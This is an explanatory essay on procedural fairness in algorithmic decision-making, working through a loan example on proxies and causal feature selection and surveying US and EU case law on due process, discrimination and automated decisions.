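# Procedural fairness and causal feature selection: can causal reasoning decide which inputs an algorithm may use?

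## Which inputs may a decision use, and why is that a question about process?

Procedural fairness is the fairness of how someone makes a decision, including what they base it on. Outcome fairness, also called distributive fairness, concerns how decisions or errors are distributed across people. Lenders, employers, courts and hospitals now leave part of many decisions to statistical models, and much of the basis for a model's decision is its list of inputs. Causal feature selection is a family of methods for choosing those inputs according to which facts about a person influence which others.

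Suppose a lender records three facts about each loan applicant: her group (A or B, which could stand for race), whether she has substantial savings, and her postcode. These facts are called features, or inputs. The lender has used past loans to build a model that estimates each applicant's chance of repayment, and approves anyone whose estimate is at least 75%. This estimate is called the prediction. Group is a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law restricts basing decisions. If the two groups tend to live in different places, postcode is a proxy for group because it carries information about which group an applicant belongs to.

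US law requires mortgage lenders to ask applicants for their race and ethnicity but forbids them to decide on that basis, as *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024) explains. The answers are in the same file as the information lenders are allowed to use, and a model built only to predict well will use anything in that file that improves its accuracy.

### Fair process and fair outcomes come apart

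The distinction between process and outcome comes from research on organisations. Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018) brought it to machine learning in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, describing it as the difference between the means of a decision and its ends. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of the field, cites evidence that people judge institutions by how fair the procedure seems as well as by whether the result favours them.

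COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, does not base its predictions on race. Its process looks fair in that respect, but many people think its outcome is unfair. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that a Black and a white defendant with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, so whether the outcome seems fair depends on which rate one compares.

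Conversely, an unfair process can satisfy demographic parity, the requirement that groups receive favourable decisions at equal rates. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives the example of a company that hires from two groups at the same rate but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The carelessly chosen recruits later perform worse, which gives their group a poor record.

*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes the same thing with two loan applicants from different groups who have nearly identical finances. Both get their loans, but one approval is based on credit score and income, and the other on employment history and collateral. A check on approvals alone would find nothing wrong. In the paper's experiments on credit, income and mortgage data, models that passed outcome tests still showed considerable differences of this kind. This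 evidence is only as good as the feature attributions behind it, which assign each feature a share of the responsibility for a prediction.

A fair process involves more than its inputs. Courts, for instance, may also ask whether the person had a chance to respond. But inputs are the part that a model's builder controls most directly. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues list four grounds on which people object to them: whether the person chose the thing recorded, how reliably it can be assessed, whether using it invades privacy, and whether it is causally related to the outcome. A postcode can be assessed reliably, but a tenant who took the only flat she could afford had little choice about hers. Only the last of the four grounds is explicitly about causes, which is a reason for some caution about how much a causal method can deliver.

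### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

The obvious remedy is unawareness, the rule that a model is fair if the protected attribute is not among its inputs. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) writes it as c(x, 0) = c(x, 1) for every x, where c is the decision, x stands for all the other features, and 0 and 1 are the two groups. Changing only the group must not change the decision. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, connect the rule to formal equality of opportunity, the ideal that positions go to the best qualified and irrelevant traits don't affect who gets them. The rule takes little effort to apply, and anyone with the list of inputs can check it.

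It fails because the remaining features can reconstruct the one that has gone. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 500 from each group, and live in three places (the figures are invented):

| Postcode | Group A | Group B | Best guess at group | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillside | 360 | 40 | A | 360 |
| Riverside | 100 | 100 | either | 100 |
| Dockside | 40 | 360 | B | 360 |
| All | 500 | 500 | | 820 |

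Someone who knows only an applicant's postcode will guess her group correctly 82% of the time, compared with half the time for someone who knows nothing about her.

Now suppose that 90% of group A and 70% of group B repay. If group were its only input, the lender would approve every A applicant and refuse every B applicant, because it requires a 75% chance of repayment. If it uses postcode instead, the repayment rates are 88% in Hillside, 80% in Riverside and 72% in Dockside, so the model approves everyone in Hillside and Riverside and refuses everyone in Dockside. As a result, 460 of the 500 A applicants (92%) and 140 of the 500 B applicants (28%) get loans, even though the model doesn't use group as an input.

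Features that are each less informative than this postcode can still reveal group membership when combined. *Classification* gives the example of a browsing history, which reveals a great deal about a person's sex even though a single visited website reveals almost nothing. In an idealised case, each feature follows a bell curve in both groups, the two averages are a fifth of a standard deviation apart, and the features are independent of one another within each group. If the groups are the same size, the best possible guess from n such features is correct with probability Φ(0.1√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That probability is 54% for one feature, 84% for a hundred and 98% for four hundred.

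Researchers have found much the same pattern in some real datasets. In US mortgage data, *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) found that location was more informative about race than income was, and that adding income to location helped very little. In Brazilian credit scoring, the first three digits of the postcode are among the features that most improve performance, according to *An experiment on the mechanisms of racial bias in ML-based credit scoring* (2020). *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023) removed sex or race from the data, along with the features strongly correlated with it. The remaining features still predicted the missing attribute well, and some discrimination persisted, which the paper attributes to proxies with a nonlinear relation to that attribute.

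One paper, however, *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025), found that unawareness did better than explicit fairness corrections on synthetic lending data. It warns that real lending records may contain stronger proxies. The result probably means that unawareness does little harm where proxies are weak. Unawareness changes the input list more than it changes the decisions when proxies are strong.

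Savings shows why deleting the proxies too is difficult. Suppose 90% of group A and 50% of group B have substantial savings. Guessing "A" for every applicant with substantial savings and "B" for everyone else would be correct for 700 of the 1,000 applicants. Savings therefore carries information about group, which makes it a proxy under the definition above, just as postcode is. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) accepts that nearly every feature may contain some such information. A lender that deleted every proxy could have almost no data left. Most people still feel that savings and postcode differ, and the difference seems to lie in how each relates to repaying a loan, which correlation with group does not capture.

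### Arrows, paths, and the gap between observing and setting

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others, and the arrows never form a loop. An arrow from savings to repayment means that a change in someone's savings would change her chance of repaying, even with the other variables in the diagram held fixed. A path is a chain of arrows. A mediator is a variable on a path from a cause to its effect, and it passes the influence along.

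The loan example needs five variables: group, postcode, savings, repayment, and the lender's decision. Group has an arrow to postcode because a history of segregated housing has led the two groups to live in different places. It also has an arrow to savings, through unequal pay and inheritance. Savings has an arrow to repayment, since a borrower with savings can lose a month's wages and still repay. Postcode has no arrow to repayment. Suppose 95% of savers and 45% of everyone else repay, whatever their group or postcode. These rates produce the 90% and 70% repayment rates above, so the whole difference in repayment between the groups runs from group through savings to repayment.

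That missing arrow, like every other one in the diagram, is a claim about the world. A real lender might add it, arguing that Dockside has fewer jobs and that living there does make repayment harder. Someone else might add parents' wealth, with arrows to both savings and postcode. Either change would alter the conclusions.

The decision is also a node in the graph, with an arrow into it from each input the lender uses. If the lender uses group, savings and postcode, group can affect the decision directly, through savings, and through postcode. Unawareness removes the direct route but leaves the other two.

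Unlike a table of correlations, the graph distinguishes observing a value from setting it. An applicant who is observed to live in Dockside has a 72% chance of repaying. If the authorities moved all 1,000 applicants to Dockside, their savings would stay the same and 80% would repay, as before the move. Carey and Wu write the observed probability as P(y | x) and the probability after setting x as P(y | do(x)), where "do" means cutting every arrow into x and fixing its value. For postcode the two probabilities differ, because the 72% reflects who lives in Dockside rather than any effect of living there. For savings they are equal, because 95% of savers repay and 95% of all applicants would repay if they all acquired substantial savings.

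So the graph supplies the distinction that correlation could not. Savings influences repayment, and postcode only travels with it.

### Who says which influences are allowed?

On the strong reading of the causal proposal, causal reasoning itself chooses the permitted inputs. A decision may use features that cause the outcome, but not those that merely accompany it. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* contains a similar rule. A ZIP code, the US postcode, is a legitimate input when an insurer prices flood cover, because it stands for terrain and past flooding. In a university application, it has no bearing on merit and probably stands in for race or social class. It is acceptable in the first decision and suspect in the second because its causal relation to the outcome differs. One attraction of this approach is that it would turn a dispute about values into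 a dispute about facts. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) recommends causality partly because it moves attention from which fairness criterion is right to what one is prepared to assume about how the data arose.

Under this rule, the lender drops group and postcode, keeps savings, and approves the savers, who make up 90% of group A and 50% of group B. Every input it still uses is a real cause of repayment, but whether the process is fair depends on what one thinks about the arrow from group to savings. If past discrimination produced the gap in savings, a lender that acts on the gap extends that injustice into lending. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers think this gives the lender a moral reason not to do so, though other reasons can outweigh it. A defender of the lender can accept the same causal graph and percentages but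 reply that the lender did not create the gap and that people who cannot repay gain little from a loan.

Much of the technical literature requires an answer to this question in advance. In *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness*, Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) present an algorithm that sorts candidate features for a data set like the lender's. It starts from a list of admissible variables, those through which a protected attribute may affect the decision, and they treat this list as "an input to the problem". In their loan example, the type and duration of the loan are admissible because the applicant chooses them. *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (2018) discusses a child-welfare hotline whose staff decide whether to send a caseworker. A direct influence of race on that decision would be impermissible, but an influence through behaviour that predicts abuse might be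 acceptable. According to the paper, policymakers, legal experts, bioethicists or the public would help draw the line.

On this modest reading, someone first chooses which causal routes are permitted, and causal reasoning can then show which features respect that choice and which let group membership influence the decision through other routes. This would still be useful, since *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) argues that causal language can make value judgments more explicit. A lender that has to write "savings: allowed" beside an arrow in a causal graph has at least exposed its judgment to challenge. *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) holds that deciding whether a path is permissible can require a normative judgment, and it distinguishes disagreement about that judgment from uncertainty about the graph itself.

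The two readings have different implications for a dispute over whether a lender may ask about an applicant's savings. If causal reasoning chooses the inputs, people who agree on the whole causal graph should have nothing left to argue about. If it only works out consequences, they can still disagree about whether the lender may ask.

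## What does the law mean by a fair process, and how do courts apply it to algorithms?

The law's idea of a fair process long predates machine learning and mostly concerns whether the person affected knows what is happening and can respond, rather than which facts the decision-maker may use.

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process forbids the government to take away someone's life, liberty or property without a fair procedure. Courts generally look for notice of what the government intends to do, a chance to be heard, a neutral decision-maker, and reasons for the decision. The guarantee binds only public bodies, so it protects a welfare claimant or a public-school teacher, but someone turned down by a private lender has to rely on statutes.

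How much procedure a person is due depends on the case. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court set out three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk; and the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard. On that basis, the court allowed the government to stop disability payments before holding a hearing. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required a hearing before welfare payments were stopped, because recipients might have nothing else to live on.

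The test resembles a comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose a program cuts 1,000 people's benefits, 100 of them wrongly, and each wrong cut costs the person $5,000 (the figures are invented). Human review of all 1,000 cases, at $200 each, would cost $200,000. If it caught every mistake, it would save those people $500,000, so the test would favour it. Judges don't do this calculation, and $5,000 matters more to a poor claimant than to a state, but the example shows why a program's error rate is so important in these cases.

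### An automated benefit cut

Idaho sets individual yearly budgets for the home care of adults with developmental disabilities. An assessor visits, fills in a form of about six pages and types the answers into a program, which starts from a fixed sum and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. One woman's budget for 2011–12 started at $24,476.75. The program subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation.

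The US District Court for the District of Idaho found serious faults in this program in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (*Memorandum Decision and Order*, 2016). The state could use only 733 of the 3,512 past records it started with to build the program, mostly because the rest were wrong or incomplete. The state's own staff expected the budget to be too low for 10% to 15% of participants. Before the state abolished human reconsideration, reviewers raised 62% of the budgets they re-examined.

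Appealing was difficult. A participant had to show that "health and safety" required more money, but nobody had defined the phrase, and the state gave no reasons when it refused. It also barred participants from using the assessor's scoring booklet at the hearing, because the publisher wanted to keep it confidential.

The judge applied *Mathews* to the booklet. Assessors copied the scores by hand from many pages, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars, so the risk of error was substantial. A protective order could limit the harm to the publisher. The judge told the state to plan for access to the booklet, written standards, a committed helper for each person appealing, and regular testing of the program. He also required reasons for refusals.

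The judge also held that the program's unreliability itself violated due process, because it deprived people of benefits arbitrarily. Due process can therefore cover the quality of a prediction as well as the chance to contest it. But he objected to bad data and missing tests, and he described the deduction for age without questioning whether age should count.

Although the participants won, the state has still not put a replacement system in place, according to the ACLU of Idaho, which represents them. Its page *K.W. v. Armstrong* was last updated in November 2025.

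### Two secret scores

Houston's school district rated teachers partly by a score that a software company, SAS, calculated from growth in their pupils' test results. For two years the score made up half of a teacher's appraisal. SAS treated the formula as a trade secret and withheld it even from the district. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), let the teachers' due process claim go forward. The teachers could not check their scores, and their expert had failed to reproduce them despite having far better access than any teacher had. Correcting one teacher's data meant running the analysis again for the whole district, which could change everyone else's result. The judge relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost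 their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory's samples had been destroyed and could not be retested. The parties in the teachers' case settled before a final ruling on the claim. According to a press release from the AFT, the teachers' national union, the district agreed to restrict its use of such scores.

The judge used "accuracy" to mean only that the company had used the right data and followed its own formula correctly. The teachers lost on the separate issue of whether the score measured good teaching. They argued that it was volatile and biased against teachers of certain kinds of class, but the court asked only whether a school board could rationally think that the score served its purpose. Under that standard, a government may use "blunt tools". A teacher could therefore challenge the use of the wrong pupils' marks, but not the district's choice to judge her by marks.

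A year earlier, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had allowed a judge to consider secret risk scores at sentencing. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales, and the trial judge mentioned this when he refused probation. Justice Bradley wrote that Loomis could at least check the 21 questions and answers on the report and dispute the resulting scores (*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, 2016). The trial judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without the scores. The court let judges keep using COMPAS, but not to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it required written cautions on each report. Freeman (2016), in *Algorithmic Injustice*, argued that the court had failed to protect due process.

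The two rulings probably differ largely because the scores carried different weight. Houston had made a low score a ground for dismissal, while the Wisconsin court found that the judge gave COMPAS little or no weight. But a judge who relies on a score can easily say afterwards that it made no difference.

Loomis also objected that COMPAS took sex into account. Bradley replied that using sex made the tool more accurate, because men reoffend more often on average and a tool that ignored this would misjudge both sexes. Loomis also had not shown that the judge relied on sex. The court did not decide whether using sex violated the constitutional rule against discrimination, because Loomis had not brought that claim.

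The court held that using sex improved accuracy without knowing how COMPAS used it. The two sides disagreed about whether COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor or only compared each offender with others of the same sex, and the dispute remained unresolved because the method was secret.

### Facts about a person and rules for everyone

The distinction between general rules and decisions about individuals helps explain why these courts said so little about the choice of inputs. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the US Supreme Court held that Denver property owners had no constitutional right to a hearing on a 40% increase in the valuation of all the city's taxable property, because the increase applied to everyone. An individual hearing is for facts particular to one person, such as whether the assessor measured her house correctly. A decision to count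 age or pupils' marks is much more like the 40% increase, because it applies to everyone the algorithm assesses.

Due process offers the most protection when the disputed fact is about one person. After a pause during the pandemic, Florida resumed eligibility reviews for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and reviewed more than four million people. The Miami Herald reported that 497,918 people lost coverage on income grounds over about a year and had not regained it by March 2024. The state's computer system applied income rules and made no predictions, but the notices it produced were nearly unreadable. Some told people that they would receive the "same type of assistance" when they were losing full coverage. In its *Findings of Fact & Conclusions of Law* (January 2026), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida noted that even experienced state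 employees could not always interpret the notices, and held that the notices violated due process.

*Case Explainer* (Avery, DeBriere and colleagues, 2026), written for an organisation that brought the case, lists what a notice must now contain: the household size, the income counted, the eligibility category and any change in it, and the income limit. In effect, the court ordered the state to disclose its inputs. In one family's case, a one-year-old girl lost her coverage, apparently because the state had not counted everyone in her household, and the state made the same mistake again after her family sued. A notice stating the household size would have let her mother spot the error. Florida has appealed, and the National Health Law Program's *Eleventh Circuit Update in Florida Medicaid Notice Case* reports that the appeals court refused to suspend the ruling in the meantime.

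### Reasons in credit, and the European rules

Private lenders in the United States have a narrower duty. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an applicant must give her the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to name the factors that actually led to the refusal, so it cannot just say "your score was too low". But the official commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against her.

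Suppose the lender in the loan example decides by postcode alone and refuses an applicant from Dockside. An honest notice would give her place of residence as the reason. She could correct a wrong address, and she might ask whether discrimination law allows the practice, but the duty to give reasons does not stop the lender from using her correct address.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers both public bodies and private companies. Article 22 gives people a right not to face a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract makes necessary, that a law authorises, or to which the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. The article also limits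 inputs by barring automated decisions based on data about race, religion, health and certain other sensitive matters, which do not include sex, unless there is explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is already an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a bank "draws strongly" on the score when it decides whether to lend. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, had argued that it only produced scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court rejected this argument because the agency could otherwise escape the rules by leaving the last step to a bank that could not explain the score.

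In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the same court considered what a company must explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that he was entitled to an intelligible account of how the company had actually used his data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to tell him how different data would have changed the result. A company that pleads trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation. The Houston judge had handled secrecy differently. He would have let SAS keep its secrets but stopped the district from using them as a basis for dismissing teachers.

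For the Dockside applicant, an explanation of this kind might be that the lender would have approved her with a Hillside address. That is true of the model, but moving there would not make her more likely to repay. The ruling requires an explanation of what changes the decision, and a feature can meet that requirement even if it has no causal effect outside the model.

### What people want from a procedure

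Psychology experiments also pointed to the importance of participation. In *Procedural Justice* (1975), John Thibaut and Laurens Walker compared mock trials in which each side presented its own case with trials in which the court controlled the evidence. Participants tended to rate the first kind as fairer, even when they lost. Thibaut and Walker distinguished control over the decision from control over what the decider hears, and later researchers called the latter "voice".

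They thought people valued voice because it helped them get a fair result, but that can't be the whole explanation. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) found that people rated a procedure fairer if they could speak after the decision, when it was too late to change anything, than if they could not speak at all. This is a problem for anyone who judges a procedure by how fair it feels, because a hearing that can't affect the decision may feel fair too.

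Gerald Leventhal (1980) proposed six rules by which people judge procedures. Choosing a model's inputs carefully can help with some of them:

| Rule | What it asks | What a choice of inputs can do |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Treat people alike, now and later | Apply one list to everyone |
| Bias suppression | Keep out self-interest and prejudice | Leave out features that carry prejudice |
| Accuracy | Use good information, with few errors | Prefer reliable and relevant features |
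| Correctability | Allow wrong decisions to be changed | Nothing |
| Representativeness | Reflect the concerns of those affected | Nothing, unless they help to write the list |
| Ethicality | Avoid deceit, bribery and intrusion | Leave out intrusive features |

Accuracy and bias suppression bear most directly on the choice of inputs, and they can conflict. According to the Wisconsin court, dropping sex from COMPAS would have made it less accurate. In the loan example, the conflict disappears once the lender knows an applicant's savings, because postcode then adds nothing to the prediction.

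### What machine learning kept and what it dropped

Machine-learning researchers adopted the part of this tradition that they could build into a model. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues treated fair process as a question of which features a model uses. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* traces procedural fairness partly to Thibaut and Walker, then defines it as judging people by criteria that do not vary systematically across protected groups. A model could meet that definition even if the people it was used to judge received no notice and could not appeal.

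There is a good case for the narrower idea, because a hearing helps only those who ask for one, and many can't. In Idaho almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and a service coordinator testified that none of her clients could manage an appeal without help. Removing a bad input before the model goes into use protects everyone it would have affected, including people who would never have learned of it. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues make a related argument for technical checks before decisions are made, though their checks cover more than inputs. They describe cryptographic methods by which an agency can prove that it applied the same rule to everyone without publishing the rule.

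Danielle Citron started the legal debate with *Technological Due Process* (2008), and her evidence supports part of this case. Programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system, and individual hearings are a poor way to find errors of that kind. But her remedies are much broader than a better list of inputs. She wanted agencies to record the facts and rules behind each decision, test their systems, and let the public comment before officials turned policy into code. Kaminski and Urban, in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), focus on the individual's power to challenge a decision.

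A list of permitted inputs cannot replace that challenge. Household size is a proper input for Medicaid, but the Florida girl lost her coverage because the state had the wrong number. A fixed list also cannot account for a relevant fact that nobody thought to include, such as a job offer that the refused borrower received last week.

Control also seems to matter to people in its own right. In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), Lee, Jain and colleagues had groups divide goods with the help of an algorithm. Letting participants adjust the result together consistently made it seem fairer to them, while explaining the result sometimes made it seem fairer and sometimes less fair. But dividing goods among a few people is very different from sentencing or lending, where the person affected can't simply be given the power to change the result.

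Citron's call for public comment is the closest of these proposals to a procedure for choosing inputs. Because a list of inputs is a rule that applies to everyone, the people it affects would need a say in writing it. US due process does not give them that say, and a private lender can draw up its list alone, subject to discrimination law.

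## Which inputs does discrimination law forbid, and how does it treat proxies?

A private lender's choice of inputs can break US discrimination law through disparate treatment or disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute, such as marking applicants down for belonging to group B. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. Postcode and savings both look neutral, so a claim over the use of either would usually be for disparate impact.

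The US Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The employer required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for jobs that people without them were already doing well, and these requirements excluded far more Black than white applicants. According to the Lawyers' Committee's *ECOA Regulation B Comment* (2025), some lenders similarly required a telephone-book listing in the applicant's own name, at a time when married couples listed their number under the husband's.

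The Equal Credit Opportunity Act's Regulation B names some of these inputs. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's current text, *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a lender can't consider whether a telephone listing is in the applicant's name but can consider whether the applicant's home has a telephone. The lender can't discount income for coming from part-time work, or use statistics about which people are likely to have children. It may include age in a statistically sound scoring system if the system doesn't mark down older applicants. Rules like these are easy to follow, but they cover only the proxies that regulators already know about.

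### Savings and postcode in court

*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) describes how disparate-impact claims proceed in employment and lending. The claimant identifies a policy and shows that it harms her group substantially more than others. The defendant can reply that the policy meets a legitimate business need or, in employment, that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The claimant can still win by showing that an alternative would serve the same need with less disparity.

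The table compares two versions of the lender from the loan example, each using a single input:

| Input | Group A approved | Group B approved | B's rate as a share of A's | Borrowers who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 92% | 28% | 30% | 512 of 600 |
| Savings | 90% | 50% | 56% | 665 of 700 |

Under an old rule of thumb, anything below 80% in the fourth column is a warning sign. Courts now tend to use other statistical tests, but these gaps are probably large enough to meet those too. A claimant could therefore challenge either input, whatever the lender intended.

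The lender would defend both inputs by saying that it needs to predict repayment. Until 2026, the official commentary on Regulation B said that an income requirement would probably be lawful if it had a "demonstrable relationship" to creditworthiness. Postcode also has such a relationship, since applicants from Hillside repay more often than those from Dockside. Under this defence, a feature must predict the outcome but doesn't have to cause it. Computer scientists who represent business necessity as a set of variables in a causal graph therefore draw a distinction that the defence doesn't require.

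Postcode is easier to challenge than savings because the lender has a better alternative to it. If the lender switched from postcode to savings, it would approve 100 more people, have 35 defaults instead of 88, and narrow the gap between the groups. A claimant who could prove this should win a challenge to postcode. To win a challenge to savings, she would need an alternative that predicts as well with a smaller gap, and the lender's file contains none.

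The legal test thus leads to the same choice as the causal graph, savings over postcode, but it does so by comparing results. If the lender had never recorded savings, the law might have allowed postcode as the best available predictor, even though postcode still wouldn't have influenced repayment.

The claimant must find the alternative, but she rarely has the lender's data. Fagan would leave this burden with her, provided she can get data for testing, because a defendant has little reason to search hard for a model that would discredit its own. She must also challenge a "policy or practice". Fagan assumes that an algorithm counts as one, but this isn't settled.

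### What "because of" means

Many US discrimination statutes forbid harming someone "because of" a protected attribute, which is causal language. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court applied the but-for test to this language. Under that test, something is a cause if changing it alone would change the outcome. An employer that fires a man for being attracted to men, but would keep a woman who is attracted to men, fires him because of his sex. Sex doesn't have to be the only cause or the main one.

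The but-for test works well when the decision-maker uses the protected attribute itself. With a proxy, the result depends on what else changes along with the attribute. Suppose the lender that uses only postcode refuses a group B applicant from Dockside. If we change her group but not her address, the lender still refuses her, so group is not a but-for cause. Applied this way, the test only rules out using group directly, as unawareness does. If we let her address change with her group, she would probably live elsewhere, because 72% of group B but only 8% of group A live in Dockside, so her group looks like a cause of the refusal.

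But her savings might change with her group too, because savings are more common in group A. The wider reading therefore counts against savings as well as postcode, while the narrow reading catches neither. (Some people doubt that race can be a cause at all, which is a separate dispute.)

The case law mostly favours the narrow reading. Changing one thing at a time suggests keeping the address fixed when race is changed. In the *Inclusive Communities* housing case (2015), the Supreme Court remarked that a property appraiser who considers a neighbourhood's schools does not act because of race. Yet *Griggs* found disparate-impact liability in a provision that also used the words "because of". The Court has since explained that such liability depends on whether the statute also refers to the consequences of an action, in phrases such as "otherwise adversely affect".

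Without such wording, courts look for a discriminatory purpose. Massachusetts used to favour veterans for state jobs, and more than 98% of its veterans were men. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court upheld the preference because the state had adopted it despite its effect on women, not because of that effect. Using a feature can therefore be constitutional even if it is an excellent proxy and its effects are foreseeable. A statistical model has no purposes, so a court would have to examine those of the people who chose its inputs.

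### How to recognise a proxy

Fagan argues that US law has no clear test for proxies, and he proposes one. In his example, a bank finds that a change of surname and the number of joint accounts predict default. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, both features lose all their predictive power, because they were useful only for revealing who was divorced.

The same is true of postcode in the loan example. In all three places, 90% of group A applicants and 70% of group B applicants repay, so postcode doesn't help predict repayment once the lender knows the group. Savings still predicts repayment within each group. Here this check distinguishes postcode from savings without a causal graph, but it won't always work. If the better-off members of each group tended to live in Hillside, postcode would predict repayment within both groups, even though living there had no effect on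 repayment.

Most real features fall somewhere between these extremes, so Fagan measures a model's "proxy power", meaning how much of the outcome the protected attribute indirectly explains. One method multiplies how closely each feature tracks the attribute by how much of the outcome the feature explains, then adds up the results. Another adds the attribute to the finished model and records how much more of the outcome the model then explains. Applied to the loan example, with everything expressed as a share of the variation in repayment, they give these results:

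| Model's only input | Multiplying | Adding group afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | 6.3% | 0% |
| Postcode | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| An exact stand-in for group | 6.3% | 0% |

The two methods rank savings and postcode in opposite orders, and neither distinguishes savings from an exact stand-in for group. Multiplying gives savings a high figure because savings account for the whole difference in repayment between the groups. The other method gives an exact stand-in a perfect score because group adds no information once the stand-in is known. Fagan warns that both methods can mislead, and he intends them for comparing equally accurate models, whereas the models here differ in accuracy. Even so, a court would need a better measure before it could decide a case by proxy power.

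Fagan's simpler rules are more convincing. A builder should not knowingly use a perfect or near-perfect substitute for a protected attribute, and should drop any proxy that can be removed without reducing accuracy. He imagines an employer hiring 100 people with a model that uses applicants' university subject. The model picks 60 men and 40 women, who are predicted to add an average of $200,000 each to annual profit. Without university subject, it picks 50 of each and the predicted profit is the same, so the employer can no longer easily claim that it needs the feature. Where removing a proxy would slightly reduce accuracy, Fagan suggests that lawmakers could eventually cap proxy power.

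### Is it lawful to choose features to narrow a gap?

In Fagan's example, ten men lose job offers when the employer drops university subject as an input. If the employer dropped it for that purpose, the men might say that the employer discriminated against them.

*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) strengthened this complaint. The Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions and repeated an old principle that an institution cannot do indirectly what it cannot do directly. Fagan thinks universities can still use race-neutral facts such as family income, even if they correlate with race. The case is harder when a university chooses income because it expects this to change the racial mix.

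A federal appeals court considered something similar in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023). A selective public high school in Virginia had dropped its entrance test and guaranteed places to the top pupils at each local middle school. Asian American applicants' share of offers then fell sharply. The court upheld the policy, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

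The opposing argument is that anyone who tries to avoid a disparate impact is already acting because of race. Justice Scalia made this argument in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), writing that disparate-impact rules put a "racial thumb on the scales". The Court ruled against New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of their racial pattern. A lender that compares models before using any of them differs from the city because it has not taken a result away from anyone.

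Scholars disagree about whether removing bias from a model needs the same legal justification as affirmative action. Fagan's proposal avoids part of the dispute because the builder only ranks neutral models and never adjusts anyone's score by group. The builder still needs data on group membership to rank them. Choosing a model this way is probably lawful in the United States for now, and it is easiest to defend when the rejected feature did not improve accuracy.

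### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably on the ground of a protected attribute, and a company can't justify it outside a few listed exceptions. Indirect discrimination means using a neutral criterion that puts a group at a particular disadvantage. A company can justify using such a criterion if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A claimant doesn't have to prove intent for either kind of discrimination.

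The EU Court of Justice sometimes treats a proxy as if it were the attribute. In *Dekker* (1990), it held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused on that ground. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district, but at a normal height elsewhere. The court said this would be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons related to ethnic origin. Otherwise it would be indirect discrimination, unless the company could justify it.

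An EU directive required equal insurance premiums for men and women but let member states exempt insurers that had reliable statistics linking sex to risk. A Belgian consumer organisation challenged the exemption, and in *Test-Achats* (2011) the court struck it down with effect from December 2012. Insurers could therefore no longer justify different premiums for men and women by showing that sex predicts risk. The Wisconsin court in the COMPAS case, by contrast, treated accuracy as a good reason to use sex.

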